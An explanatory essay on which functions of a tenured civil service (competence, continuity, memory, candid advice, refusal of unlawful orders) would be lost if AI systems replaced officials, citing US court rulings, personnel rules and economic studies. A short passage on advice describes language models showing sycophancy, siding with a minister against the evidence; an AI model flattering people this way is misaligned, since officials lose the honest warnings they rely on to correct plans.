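# Which functions of a tenured civil service would be lost if AI replaced officials

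## What is a tenured civil service for, and what would replacing it with AI mean?

A civil service is the body of appointed officials who carry out a government's work. They pay pensions, review medicines, buy spare parts for the armed forces and prosecute crimes. The United States federal government employs more than two million of them. Agencies hire most of them on merit, as career officials who stay when the government changes. A much smaller number are political appointees, whom elected leaders choose and can dismiss at will.

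Supporters of a tenured civil service say it provides competence, continuity, institutional memory, impartial treatment of citizens, resistance to corruption, and officials who can refuse or report unlawful orders. Governments have now begun to give AI systems work that officials used to do. If such systems took over whole jobs, some of these benefits might survive because they come from the work itself, which a machine may do as well as a person. Others may depend on the work being done by a person whose job is protected.

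### Merit and tenure

Two sets of rules shape a career civil service, and people often confuse them. Under a merit system, agencies hire people for tested ability rather than party loyalty or connections. Tenure means that superiors can remove an official only for stated cause, and that the official can appeal. In US federal law, an agency may remove most career employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and it must first give them notice and a chance to answer. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) took that wording from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and applied it to a fired prosecutor.

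Merit hiring and tenure can exist without each other. American presidents pick federal judges partly for their politics, and the judges then hold office for life, which is tenure without a merit system. A government could also hire by strict examination and fire at will. An agency that replaced officials with AI could keep something close to a merit system, because it can test competing systems harder than any entrance examination tests people, but the purchase would give the winning system nothing like tenure.

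American law regulated entry to the civil service before it gave officials general protection against removal. From at least the early nineteenth century until shortly after the Civil War, federal jobs followed the "spoils system", in which employees came and went with the party in power. Congress authorised the president to write rules for a civil service in 1871, and in 1883 it passed the Pendleton Act, which declared that no public employee owed a party money or political service. That Act dealt mainly with entry, and a general protection against removal followed in 1912. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 rebuilt the system for challenging dismissals. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that some employees hired outside the competitive examinations could not use that system, and Congress widened access to it two years later.

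### Six functions

Debates over tenure often focus on fairness to employees, but the law professor Nick Bednar argues in *Slaughter's Silence* (2026) that the larger reason for tenure is administrative capacity, meaning an agency's ability to carry out faithfully the laws that Congress has passed. An agency whose workforce turned over every four years would have less of it. The six functions make up this capacity, and each is easiest to see in an official at work.

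The most obvious purpose of tenure is to build competence. A reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration has to judge from a manufacturer's evidence whether a product is safe and effective. That skill takes years to acquire, and fewer people would spend those years if they might lose the job at the next election.

Continuity means that work continues after the government that began it leaves office. Maurene Comey, who joined the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan in 2015, worked on the cases against Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The Maxwell prosecution began under one president and reached its verdict under the next.

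Institutional memory is knowledge of how an office works and why it came to work that way. Much of it is unwritten and held by workers such as procurement clerks. When a team of staff at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, set out to automate routine tasks, they had to interview the workers who did those tasks before they could build anything. Marcus Miller, who helped build the automations, says in EIN Presswire's *Bot boost* that mapping the work with employees gave the team a much more detailed view of how people use the agency's systems.

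A Social Security clerk treats claimants impartially by applying the same disability criteria to a donor to the governing party as to a supporter of its opponents. Resistance to corruption matters most where officials handle large sums. *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency supports between $55 billion and $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year. A contracting officer there who took a bribe from a supplier would risk losing a salary and a pension. Tenure also gives an officer who refuses less to fear from a superior who wanted that supplier to win.

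The last function is refusal and disclosure, which means declining to carry out orders that are unlawful or gravely wrong, and reporting wrongdoing to an inspector, a legislature, a court or the press. Late in 2025 senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security told the leaders of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to submit a staffing plan that cut the workforce by half. FEMA's own supervisors objected. In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Illston, ruled the plan unlawful, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). The supervisors' objection stopped short of refusal, which federal law gives employees some protection for when obeying would mean breaking the law. But it shows the most ordinary form of this function, in which people who know an agency tell their superiors that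 a plan is wrong.

### From assistance to substitution

The phrase "AI in government" covers arrangements that affect these functions very differently. In the mildest, AI helps an official who stays in the post and still makes the decision. For example, a reviewer might have a system summarise a file and then read the file anyway. Under human sign-off, the system makes the decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect, though an approver with too little time for each case may end up approving everything. AI substitution goes further by having AI systems do the officials' work and eliminating their posts.

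US agencies use AI widely, but mostly in the milder forms. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov (2026), the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, counted 3,611 uses of AI in its April 2026 inventory, more than double the total a year earlier. This total is a poor measure of how much work has moved from officials to AI, because it counts uses rather than posts. A transcription tool can add as much to it as a system that screens benefit claims.

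The newer development is agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. In a survey that ExecutiveGov cites, 53 per cent of federal technology executives were exploring or piloting such systems and 15 per cent had already put them to use. ServiceNow, a company that sells software of this kind, paid for the survey, so the figures are at best a rough indication. Particular deployments are more informative:

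- At the Food and Drug Administration, agents help staff to manage meetings, review products before they go on sale and watch for problems afterwards.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs uses agents at its contact centre to collect patients' information. In July 2026 it gave the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, under which agents are to route triage cases and verify benefits.
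- The Internal Revenue Service uses Salesforce's agents to process requests in its Office of Chief Counsel, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty. A Salesforce executive, Paul Tatum, said that the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

Tatum's assurance is a vendor's description of its own product. If it is accurate, an official still decides each case.

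The Defense Logistics Agency appears to have gone further. In March 2026 its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, was still exploring the idea of a "digital employee", which Collins (2026), in *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation*, described as an assistant to augment staff's daily work. By September the agency had nearly 200 agentic bots "running autonomously", the chief information officer said in Konkel (2026), *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*. Unlike these, the agency's older bots follow fixed steps to notify suppliers, fetch proof of delivery and generate reports. They saved about 18,000 hours of staff time across 20 uses, according to EIN Presswire, or roughly what nine full-time employees work in a year.

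A bot that runs "autonomously" may still have little authority. It can chase delivery receipts without supervision and never decide anything that matters to a supplier or a soldier. In October 2026, officials from the same agency were still presenting AI as a way to help personnel decide faster, according to MeriTalk. None of these accounts describes an agency that has abolished a class of posts because AI now does the work.

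AI could still replace officials without anyone deciding that it should. An agency might lose staff for other reasons, leave the posts empty, and later hand the work to software because nobody is left to do it. The Internal Revenue Service has already lost staff this way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned in March 2026 that workforce cuts there had left fewer employees with the skills to develop and support AI tools. An agency in that position depends more on its supplier and has fewer people who can tell when the supplier's system goes wrong.

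### Tenure is weakening at the same time

While agencies adopt AI, President Donald Trump's administration is cutting back tenure, partly through a new category of federal job called Schedule Policy/Career. The federal Office of Personnel Management issued the rule creating the category in February 2026, and the rule took effect in March. On 3 June Trump ordered close to 8,000 posts into it. The people in these posts remain non-partisan career staff but lose the procedures and appeals that protected them from dismissal (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*).

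A senior administration official estimated that 97 per cent of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The personnel agency had earlier expected about 50,000 posts to move, some 2 per cent of the workforce, and the president can add more. Its director, Scott Kupor, defends the change by saying that people in policy jobs may hold any political views that do not stop them from carrying out lawful orders. He also says that the new category involves no loyalty tests and leaves whistleblower protections unchanged. Opponents have sued, and Justice Connection (2026) supports their lawsuit in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*, arguing that many of the affected employees have no real discretion over policy. The group notes that until now the government could fire only a few thousand people, mostly political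 appointees, for their political views. Its figure of tens of thousands of reclassified employees is closer to the number the rule could cover than to the number of posts in the June order.

The other challenge is constitutional. Article II of the US Constitution vests the executive power in the president, and the administration argues that a president may therefore dismiss executive officials regardless of what Congress has enacted. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court accepted this argument for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect them from dismissal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors.

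Neither case concerned career officials. The commissioners were principal officers, who run agencies and answer to no other officer below the president. American law distinguishes them from inferior officers, who exercise significant authority under supervision, and from ordinary employees. But the majority wrote more broadly: "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that this language was exceptionally broad, and found it notable that the justices made no exception for civil service protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists civil service tenure among the matters the decision may affect. Bednar considers a narrow reading the only defensible one, because the majority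 did not overrule *United States v. Perkins*, an older precedent that lets Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers. But he expects the administration to use the broad reading anyway.

The Comey case tested the broad reading. On 16 July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Comey by email, citing Article II and no reason connected with her work. The department admitted in court that her reviews had rated her "outstanding" from 2019 to 2024. She alleges that it fired her because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, is an adversary of the president, or because of political views that officials attributed to her. On 26 October 2026 Furman ruled that the dismissal violated the 1978 Act and that Article II did not excuse it, because nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent allow Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers. He added that a lower court could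 not treat that precedent as overruled.

Furman's ruling is narrow. The department may still dismiss prosecutors if it follows the statute, and Furman did not decide whether the firing was political, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. The department told ABC News that it will appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. In *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, George Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed federal employees, argues that this decision and the Comans ruling matter to career workers who received similar letters. He may be right, but the higher courts have not settled the question.

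### Which official would AI replace?

The loss from replacing an official with AI therefore depends on whether the official had tenure. Replacing a tenured official removes whatever tenure supplied. If a superior could already dismiss the official at will, part of that loss came earlier and AI did not cause it. The part already lost is career independence, an official's ability to displease superiors without losing livelihood or prospects. Officials without it still have a conscience, a professional reputation and the option of resigning and telling a reporter why. Replacing them with AI would remove those too.

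For now, the two changes affect different people. Schedule Policy/Career applies to senior staff who shape policy, while most of the agents described above handle enquiries, records and supply paperwork. That work is largely done by junior employees, who formally keep their tenure, so in the near term AI would more often replace protected officials than unprotected ones. A Supreme Court decision extending *Slaughter* to the whole workforce would reverse that.

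Legal protections are also weaker in practice than on paper. Comey waited fifteen months for a judgment and had another job by then, so her reinstatement amounted to about five months' back pay. Survey figures that Bednar gives suggest that employees have lost confidence in their protections. In 2024, 72 per cent of federal employees believed that they could report a violation of law without fear of reprisal, but in a later survey only 22.5 per cent felt confident that they could report one without retaliation. The surveys worded the question differently and may have reached different groups, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about fifty points. Replacing officials with AI in 2026 would therefore lose less than the textbook account of the civil service suggests, though treating the frightened workforce of 2026 as the norm would understate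 what a secure one can do.

A deeper disagreement is whether career independence is worth keeping. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision reasoned that subordinates must be removable so that they answer to the president, and the president to the people. On that view, an AI system that carries out every lawful instruction is close to the ideal subordinate. Bednar replies that presidents get more done through a capable workforce than through a closely controlled one, and that appointees make worse decisions when nobody dares to tell them the truth. Both sides could agree on what AI would change and still disagree about whether the change would be a loss.

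### A test for what would survive

Three questions help to sort the functions.

Some of an official's functions depend only on the quality of the work, while others also depend on the official's position. An accurate review of a new medicine is valuable whoever wrote it, so an AI system that reviews medicines as accurately preserves that benefit. A warning to a minister is different, because part of its value comes from the adviser's freedom to give it. An AI system has no salary to lose, but it does have a controller, meaning whoever can change its instructions, training or supplier. A controller who dislikes the warnings can stop them without threatening anyone.

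An AI system could be changed faster than a tenured civil service, and with less public notice. Trump ordered the revival of the plan that became Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office, in January 2025. It took more than sixteen months, a published rule, lists from every agency and a second order to settle the first 8,000 posts, and newspapers, unions and courts followed each step. One prosecutor's dismissal led to a 55-page public judgment. Whoever controls an AI system could rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and apply them to every case it handles from then on. Unless a law required a record, people outside the agency might learn of the change only from its effects, if at all.

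Many officials can now resist an order, and replacing them with one AI system would leave that ability to only a few people. Suppose someone in power wanted disability claims from one region turned down. Today the order would have to pass through many managers and clerks. Some would comply, but any of them could object, delay or call a journalist, and the person giving the order could not know in advance who would. If one system decided the claims, the order would have to reach only the few people who maintain it. The concentration can extend beyond a single agency, since the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Internal Revenue Service already buy AI agents from the same company.

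## Can AI supply the competence and candid advice that secure careers were meant to produce?

Competence should be the easiest of the six functions for AI to preserve, since its value lies in the work itself. Candid advice is harder to replace because it also requires an adviser willing to tell a superior that a favourite plan will fail.

Hiring by examination may bring in abler people than hiring by party loyalty, and tenure may make the same people better at their jobs by giving them time to learn and a reason to try. Economists have used past reforms to find out how much each contributes to competence, and the answer affects what a government would lose by replacing officials with AI.

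### Hiring abler people

Until the 1850s the directors of the East India Company handed out posts in British India's civil service, mostly to relatives and acquaintances. Parliament then replaced their patronage with a competitive examination. Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, compared how the two kinds of officer performed as heads of Indian districts between 1846 and 1885. Officers chosen by examination were about 18 percentage points (some 70 per cent) more likely to earn a good mention in annual evaluations. Almost all of this advantage came from candidates with high marks. Those with the lowest marks performed no better than the directors' nominees.

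A recent reform in Chile introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the chief executives of public hospitals. Muñoz and Otero (2025) found in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* that the reform cut hospital mortality by 8 per cent, as executives who had studied management replaced doctors who had not. The figure reflects both changes, so it does not isolate the effect of competitive recruitment.

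However, better recruits do not guarantee better results. The Pendleton Act introduced exams in US customs offices. Moreira and Pérez (2024) found in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* that the reform brought in staff with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but did not make revenue collection significantly more cost-effective. Districts hired more people into posts exempt from the exams, and the reform did not change how top managers were chosen.

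A government that buys AI still has to select a product, and the Indian examinations show how selection can go wrong. Among British candidates, marks in the entrance examination strongly predicted later marks in Indian law, history and languages. Among Indian candidates they barely predicted later marks at all, and the few Indians who got in then outscored their British colleagues by a wide margin. The examination could rank the kind of candidate its designers had in mind, but it misjudged Indian candidates. An AI system differs from any human candidate far more than these two groups differed from each other, so a high mark on a test written for people is weak evidence that it can do the job.

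### Keeping people long enough to learn

The Pendleton Act's effect on post offices is easier to measure. At first the Act covered only offices with at least fifty employees, in 23 cities. A presidential order extended it to 556 more in 1893. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, compared the change in performance in each group of reformed cities with the change over the same years in cities the Act did not yet cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between cities and any trend common to all of them.

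The main measure was the number of mistakes each post office made in routing mail to other cities. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch, recorded these mistakes, so post offices could not underreport their own. Errors fell by 15 to 20 per cent after the reform, and the same pattern appeared after both waves. Before the reform, errors in the two groups of cities had followed similar trends. In the first-wave cities, for which there were also statistics on free home delivery, each carrier handled 8 to 10 per cent more mail and the cost of handling each item fell by 10 to 12 per cent.

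Aneja and Xu's data suggested that the gains came from something other than merit hiring, which they had expected to be the cause, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024). Only new recruits sat the examinations, and five years after the reform, patronage appointees still made up half of the average reformed office. The new recruits differed little from their predecessors in age, literacy or origin, though these are crude measures of ability.

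The reform changed how long people stayed. Across the whole sample, 18 per cent of postal workers left in an average year, and departures surged around presidential elections. The reform cut the annual rate by about a quarter. It reduced departures as much among patronage appointees as among those who had passed an examination, and errors fell most in election years, when the winning party had previously cleared out the staff. The customs study does not necessarily contradict this. As Aneja and Xu point out, an earlier version of it drew on only eleven districts, and their own estimate lies within its margin of error.

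Tenure helped the post office partly by preventing the disruption of losing trained sorters every four years. Software would prevent it too, since a sorting program would retain its routes after an election. But sorting mail is simple work with visible errors, and Aneja and Xu expect the effects of political insulation to vary with seniority.

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared career managers and political appointees in senior posts, using the scores from 0 to 100 that President George W. Bush's administration gave federal programmes. Half of each score depended on results and the rest on purpose, planning and management. Across 614 programmes, those under career managers averaged about 70 points and those under Senate-confirmed appointees about 64. Appointees tended to run larger programmes, which may be harder to manage, but their programmes still scored 5 to 6 points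 lower after Lewis adjusted for size, type of programme and political origins.

The managers' backgrounds may explain why. About seven in ten career managers had worked in the bureau before they led it, compared with one in four Senate-confirmed appointees, and they had held the top post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20. Prior work in the bureau and longer time in the post were both associated with higher scores. Appointees had more education and more private-sector management experience, but neither was linked to performance.

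The grades are an imperfect measure. White House budget staff helped to set them, and programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which suggests that politics influenced the grades. When Lewis used the scheme's five broad ratings instead of the numerical scores, the gap was no longer statistically significant in his full models. But an administration that skewed the grades would more likely have favoured its own appointees, which would hide part of the gap.

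A follow-up by Nick Gallo and Lewis covered 1,016 programmes. According to its abstract, reproduced in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), appointees who came from the campaign or party scored lower than other appointees or career executives. Being an appointee may therefore matter less than why the president chose that person.

### Why an official would bother to learn

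Long service alone does not make an official competent. Much of what an expert official knows, such as how an agency keeps its records or how a rule works in practice, has little value to other employers. An official who spends years learning it and then loses the post has wasted the effort. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model this problem mathematically as a game between a legislature and an official.

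The game lasts two periods. In each, the official chooses a policy *x*, and the outcome is *y* = *x* + *ω*, where *ω* is everything outside anyone's control, such as the weather in a harvest forecast. The official must guess *ω* unless they have learned the job, in which case they know it before choosing. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, while the official wants some other number, *b*. The legislature sets the official's discretion, *D*, and the official can choose any policy between −*D* and *D*.

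Officials are either "zealots," who care about policy outcomes, or "slackers," who care only about pay. In the first period, an official decides whether to learn the job, which takes an amount *c* of time and effort. At the end of the period, the official decides whether to leave for an outside wage, *w*, or try to stay for a lower government wage, *r*. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability *p*, so *p* measures the security of tenure.

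Slackers never learn, because learning earns them nothing, and they leave as soon as they can for the higher wage. A zealot who plans to stay will learn the job if

*G*₁ + *p* × [*G*₂ − (*w* − *r*)] ≥ *c*

This is Gailmard and Patty's condition with its terms regrouped. *G*₁ is what the zealot gains from better-informed policy in the first period. *G*₂ is how much better, by her own standards, second-period policy will be if she stays as an expert than if a newcomer takes over. The difference *w* − *r* is the pay she gives up by staying.

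The model assumes that *G*₁ is smaller than *c*, so nobody learns the job for the benefit of one period alone. If, in invented units, *G*₁ is 3, *c* is 5, *G*₂ is 6 and the lost pay is 2, the left-hand side is 3 + 4*p*. Learning is then worthwhile only if the zealot has at least an even chance of keeping her post. Under a spoils system, *p* is close to zero, so even a zealot has no reason to learn the job.

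Besides secure tenure, the zealot needs to expect that she can use what she learns. The legislature gives her that chance by widening her discretion. It gains from doing so as long as *b* is not too far from 0, because an expert can correct for *ω* and make outcomes predictable, even though she steers them towards her own ideal. A novice with discretion would steer outcomes the same way but could not correct for *ω*, so the legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows is a novice.

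The game has only two possible outcomes. In one, nobody gains expertise, and officials carry out a fixed policy until they leave. In the other, zealots gain expertise, stay and shift policy towards their own views, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence". Neither outcome produces the neutral expert of civil service theory unless officials and legislators want exactly the same thing.

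The model leaves out any way for the legislature to pay officials for expertise or punish them for bad outcomes. It also leaves out officials' motives other than policy and money, such as pride in their work. But it explains why tenure and discretion tend to go together, and its central prediction, that secure jobs encourage people to learn, fits what happened in the post offices.

### What changes when software does the learning

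An AI system does not need tenure or discretion as a reward for learning. Its developer pays for the training and recovers the money from customers. In the model, a system that could work out *ω* and had no *b* of its own would be the neutral expert that Gailmard and Patty rule out among people. A legislature could then have expertise without letting experts pull policy towards their own preferences. This is a serious argument for AI in government, because it addresses a drawback of career officials that their defenders seldom admit.

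General training does not teach an AI system how a particular agency works. Somebody must still pay to acquire that knowledge, and some of it exists only in the heads of staff who may leave before anyone records it. A supplier with a two-year contract has the same reason to skimp on this work as an official who expects to be fired, although the government can help by paying for the extra work in the contract.

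The model's other weakness is that it assumes officials answer only to the legislature. In the United States, Congress writes the laws, but people who answer to the president would configure the AI system. The system could therefore replace the officials' *b* with an agency head's, and Congress would gain only if the agency head's aims were closer to its own than the officials' were.

All this assumes that AI can do the work, and there is little public evidence from US agencies on whether it can. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat from Illinois, said that some AI and automation tools the Department of Veterans Affairs had rolled out to its employees produced incorrect information and even slowed production, ExecutiveGov reports. Her remark does not measure how common these problems are. The Defense Logistics Agency's count of staff hours saved measures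 speed but leaves out mistakes.

A better test would copy the post office study. An agency could introduce an AI system in some offices before others and have people outside those offices count the errors in both. The system should be compared with the officials it would replace, since they make mistakes too. Without such a count, a government cannot tell whether the system does the work as well as the officials did or only produces as much of it.

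### Telling superiors what they do not want to hear

Even a system that passed this test might give poor advice. An adviser is most useful to the public when a superior is about to make a mistake and would rather not know. Career officials have reason to speak up then, because they cannot easily lose their jobs for it and many of them care how the policy turns out. That concern for policy is the zeal in Gailmard and Patty's model, where it also has a drawback, because a zealot may exaggerate the risks of a plan she dislikes.

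For a minister who wants to hear the truth, AI might be a more candid adviser than a tenured official. Even tenured officials often keep quiet, because a superior who cannot fire them can still deny them promotion or interesting work. An AI system has no career to protect and need not have a favourite policy. It could give the minister the best case against a plan at any hour, in private, without embarrassing anyone.

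The problem arises when a minister does not want candid advice. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. As a result, models tend to side with the user against the evidence, which is known as sycophancy. This can happen without any instruction, and whoever controls the model has no reason to correct it if they like it.

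A minister learns little from the endorsement of an adviser who also endorses most unsound plans. Suppose half of a minister's plans are sound and an adviser endorses every sound one. If the adviser also endorses one unsound plan in five, an endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to 83 per cent. If the adviser endorses four in five, the chance rises only to 56 per cent.

Agencies can test whether advice changes to suit a minister more easily in AI than in people. They could give a system the same facts a thousand times, telling it in half the trials that the minister supports the plan and in the other half that the minister opposes it, and compare the advice. No one could run that experiment on a permanent secretary. But the result holds only until whoever controls the system changes its version or instructions.

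The FEMA staffing plan, to which the agency's own supervisors objected, shows how an AI system's advice differs from an official's. If the leadership had asked an AI system to write the plan instead, a well-designed system might have warned that the cuts would leave the agency unable to do its job. The leaders could then have rephrased the request, told the system to leave out objections, or tried another product until they had a plan without the warning. Nobody who read that plan would have known about the warning. The leaders could not remove the supervisors' objections in this way, and the supervisors still worked at the agency and could repeat them.

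Officials can also raise problems that nobody has asked about. An AI system could do the same if its designers gave it access to the right information and a way to reach someone with authority, but a superior who found the interruptions tiresome could turn them off. Replacing officials with AI would therefore make candour depend again on the person who is supposed to receive it, which tenure exists to prevent.

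### Who would judge the AI's work?

A government that relies on AI for expertise still needs people who can tell whether that expertise is real, and Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that it may struggle to find them. In the invented example, a zealot learned the job because staying on as an expert was worth 6 to her. If an AI system makes most of the decisions, she has less influence over policy, and the value of staying might fall to 3. The left-hand side of the condition then becomes 3 + *p*, which is below the cost of 5 even if her job is completely secure. An agency could therefore keep tenure for all its remaining staff and still find that few of them master the work.

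Current plans for recruiting AI specialists do not solve this. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Tech Force, a federal programme to speed up the adoption of AI, employs early-career technologists for two-year terms, during which they receive training and meet managers from partner companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Two years may be enough for people whose skills are useful everywhere, but it is too short to make learning the details of disability law worthwhile. Someone who knows only the software may not notice an error in a disability decision.

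The Department of Veterans Affairs has said its strategy will create an AI Corps of ten subject experts to lead work on model design, data science and AI literacy. Ten people could set standards for a department of that size, but they could not check many of its decisions.

Some checks work without expert officials. The railway clerks who counted misrouted letters did not need to know how to run a post office. Claimants notice when a payment fails to arrive, auditors can recalculate a sample of pensions, and a second AI system from a different supplier can check the first one's work. For tasks whose errors outsiders can see and count, AI could probably preserve most of the competence that tenure used to produce, and it may do better on some.

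A medicines reviewer who approves an unsafe drug, by contrast, may not learn of the mistake for years, and only another expert could have spotted it in the file. A regulator that handed this work to AI could at first check the system against the judgement of the reviewers it still employed. As they retired, fewer people could make that comparison, and young scientists would have little reason to spend years learning how. The agency's decisions might remain as good as before, but the government would become less able to tell whether they were.

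## Would continuity and institutional memory survive?

American post offices made fewer mistakes once trained sorters stopped losing their jobs after elections. Stable staffing keeps services running and preserves institutional memory. It also limits how abruptly a new leader can change what the government does, because a large body of long-serving officials takes time to redirect. AI could preserve continuity and memory but remove that limit.

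### Keeping services running after an election

In Brazil, municipalities run most primary schools, and a new mayor can replace many of their staff. About 60 per cent of headmasters in municipal schools are political appointees. Two-thirds of the teachers have passed an examination and hold secure jobs, but the municipality can still move them between schools.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing municipalities where the ruling party barely lost with municipalities where it barely won. A few votes either way are close to chance, so the two groups should be alike in everything except the change of party. A comparison of all towns that changed party with all those that did not would mislead, because voters often throw out a mayor whose schools are already getting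 worse. In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues checked 42 characteristics from the year before the election, and only one jumped at the line between losing and winning.

A year after the election, test scores were lower where the party had changed, by 0.08 standard deviations among fourth-graders and 0.05 among eighth-graders. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) These differences are about a third the size of the effect of successful reforms such as smaller classes. The change of party also raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers new to their school by 11 points.

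The staff changes are the most likely cause of the fall in scores. Schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control had neither the extra turnover nor the lower scores, which rules out a local recession or crime wave. Municipalities that changed party did not spend less on education, and scores fell whether the winner came from the left or the right. After a change of party, headmasters in the affected schools had on average 1.8 fewer years of experience in the role, and teachers had less education. In slides from 2018, Akhtari and colleagues estimated that these weaker qualifications explain roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the fall. The upheaval itself probably caused much of the rest, since headmasters and teachers in these schools gave worse reports of programmes for pupils and of staff training.

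The size of the harm seems to depend on the country. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores when he applied the same method to Chile.

Software would remove this cause of disruption because it would stay in place when the mayor left. The routines people had built around it could continue too. But a new mayor could still replace the supplier. If one contract covered every school in town, that change would disrupt all of them at once.

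### Depending on a supplier

AI suppliers also retire their models on their own schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On 11 June 2026 it gave notice that it would shut the model down on 11 December, sixteen months after release, for customers who build their own software on it. At that pace, an agency would change models three times in one presidential term.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Preview versions may get only two weeks. It names a replacement for each model and advises customers to run typical requests through both before they switch. Few officials give six months' notice before they resign, so an agency could manage a planned retirement. At each replacement, the agency would still have to check that the new model decided borderline claims as the old one had.

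A withdrawal can also come without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison had a program sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it received an error message at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order.

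The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, and users saw an error message with instructions to switch to an older one. An agency that relied only on Fable 5 would have had to stop work for almost three weeks or switch to the older model without testing it. Here the government itself gave the order, but a department can also fall out with its supplier, as the Defense Department and Anthropic did.

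Suppliers can also change the price. Through its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, obtained chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned that agencies would have lost their bargaining power by the time these offers ended, because staff who have built their work around one product find it painful to switch.

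The prices have since begun to change. GSA (2026) announced that agencies would pay OpenAI for what they use, at a 50 per cent discount, for 27 months from October 2026. Anthropic has made a similar change, with a 40 per cent discount, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Suppliers still compete, as Google has extended its price of 47 cents per agency until the end of February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The OpenAI terms run out at the end of 2028, three weeks before the next presidential inauguration, so agencies would have to negotiate a renewal during a change of government, when they are least able to bargain.

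A government that ran on AI would probably provide steadier services through elections than Brazil's municipal schools do. It would gain little over a tenured workforce, which already stays through elections, and it would take on a new risk. It could limit that risk by keeping a backup system ready and enough staff to do the urgent work by hand, but keeping those staff would reduce the savings.

### Written records and unwritten knowledge

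A government keeps much of its institutional memory in files, which AI can search far faster than people can. If a new minister asks why a benefit excludes a certain group of claimants, an official might remember two or three relevant memos and look for the others by hand. An AI system connected to the archive could search thousands in minutes, and even a clerk on their first day could use it. Language models sometimes produce claims that no document supports, so the system would have to link each answer to its sources and someone would have to check them.

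Officials also know things that nobody has written down. One may know that a rule has odd wording because a committee chairman would not accept anything plainer. Another may know that one county's flood figures always come in too low, or which state engineer will answer the phone on a Sunday. People leave such things out of the files because they are embarrassing, seem obvious, or matter only when something goes wrong.

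FEMA has recently lost many of the people who held this kind of knowledge. According to *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, 4,321 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year, about 17 per cent of the workforce and 55 per cent more than the year before. Over the next seven and a half months another 2,545 left, while the agency hired 134. Senior staff left fastest. FEMA normally has 95 to 100 senior executives, and 58 of them left in a little under a year, compared with about 13 a year before.

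Officials at headquarters and in seven of FEMA's ten regions told the auditors that the agency had lost leadership and institutional knowledge through these departures. This was the impression of people who stayed, and nobody measured the loss. Officials in one region said the loss of leaders had not affected them much. FEMA told reporters that it still had experienced leaders, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it has rehired some of the staff it had let go. Stronger tenure would not have protected everyone, because FEMA's largest group of employees, about 11,000 people, works on temporary appointments.

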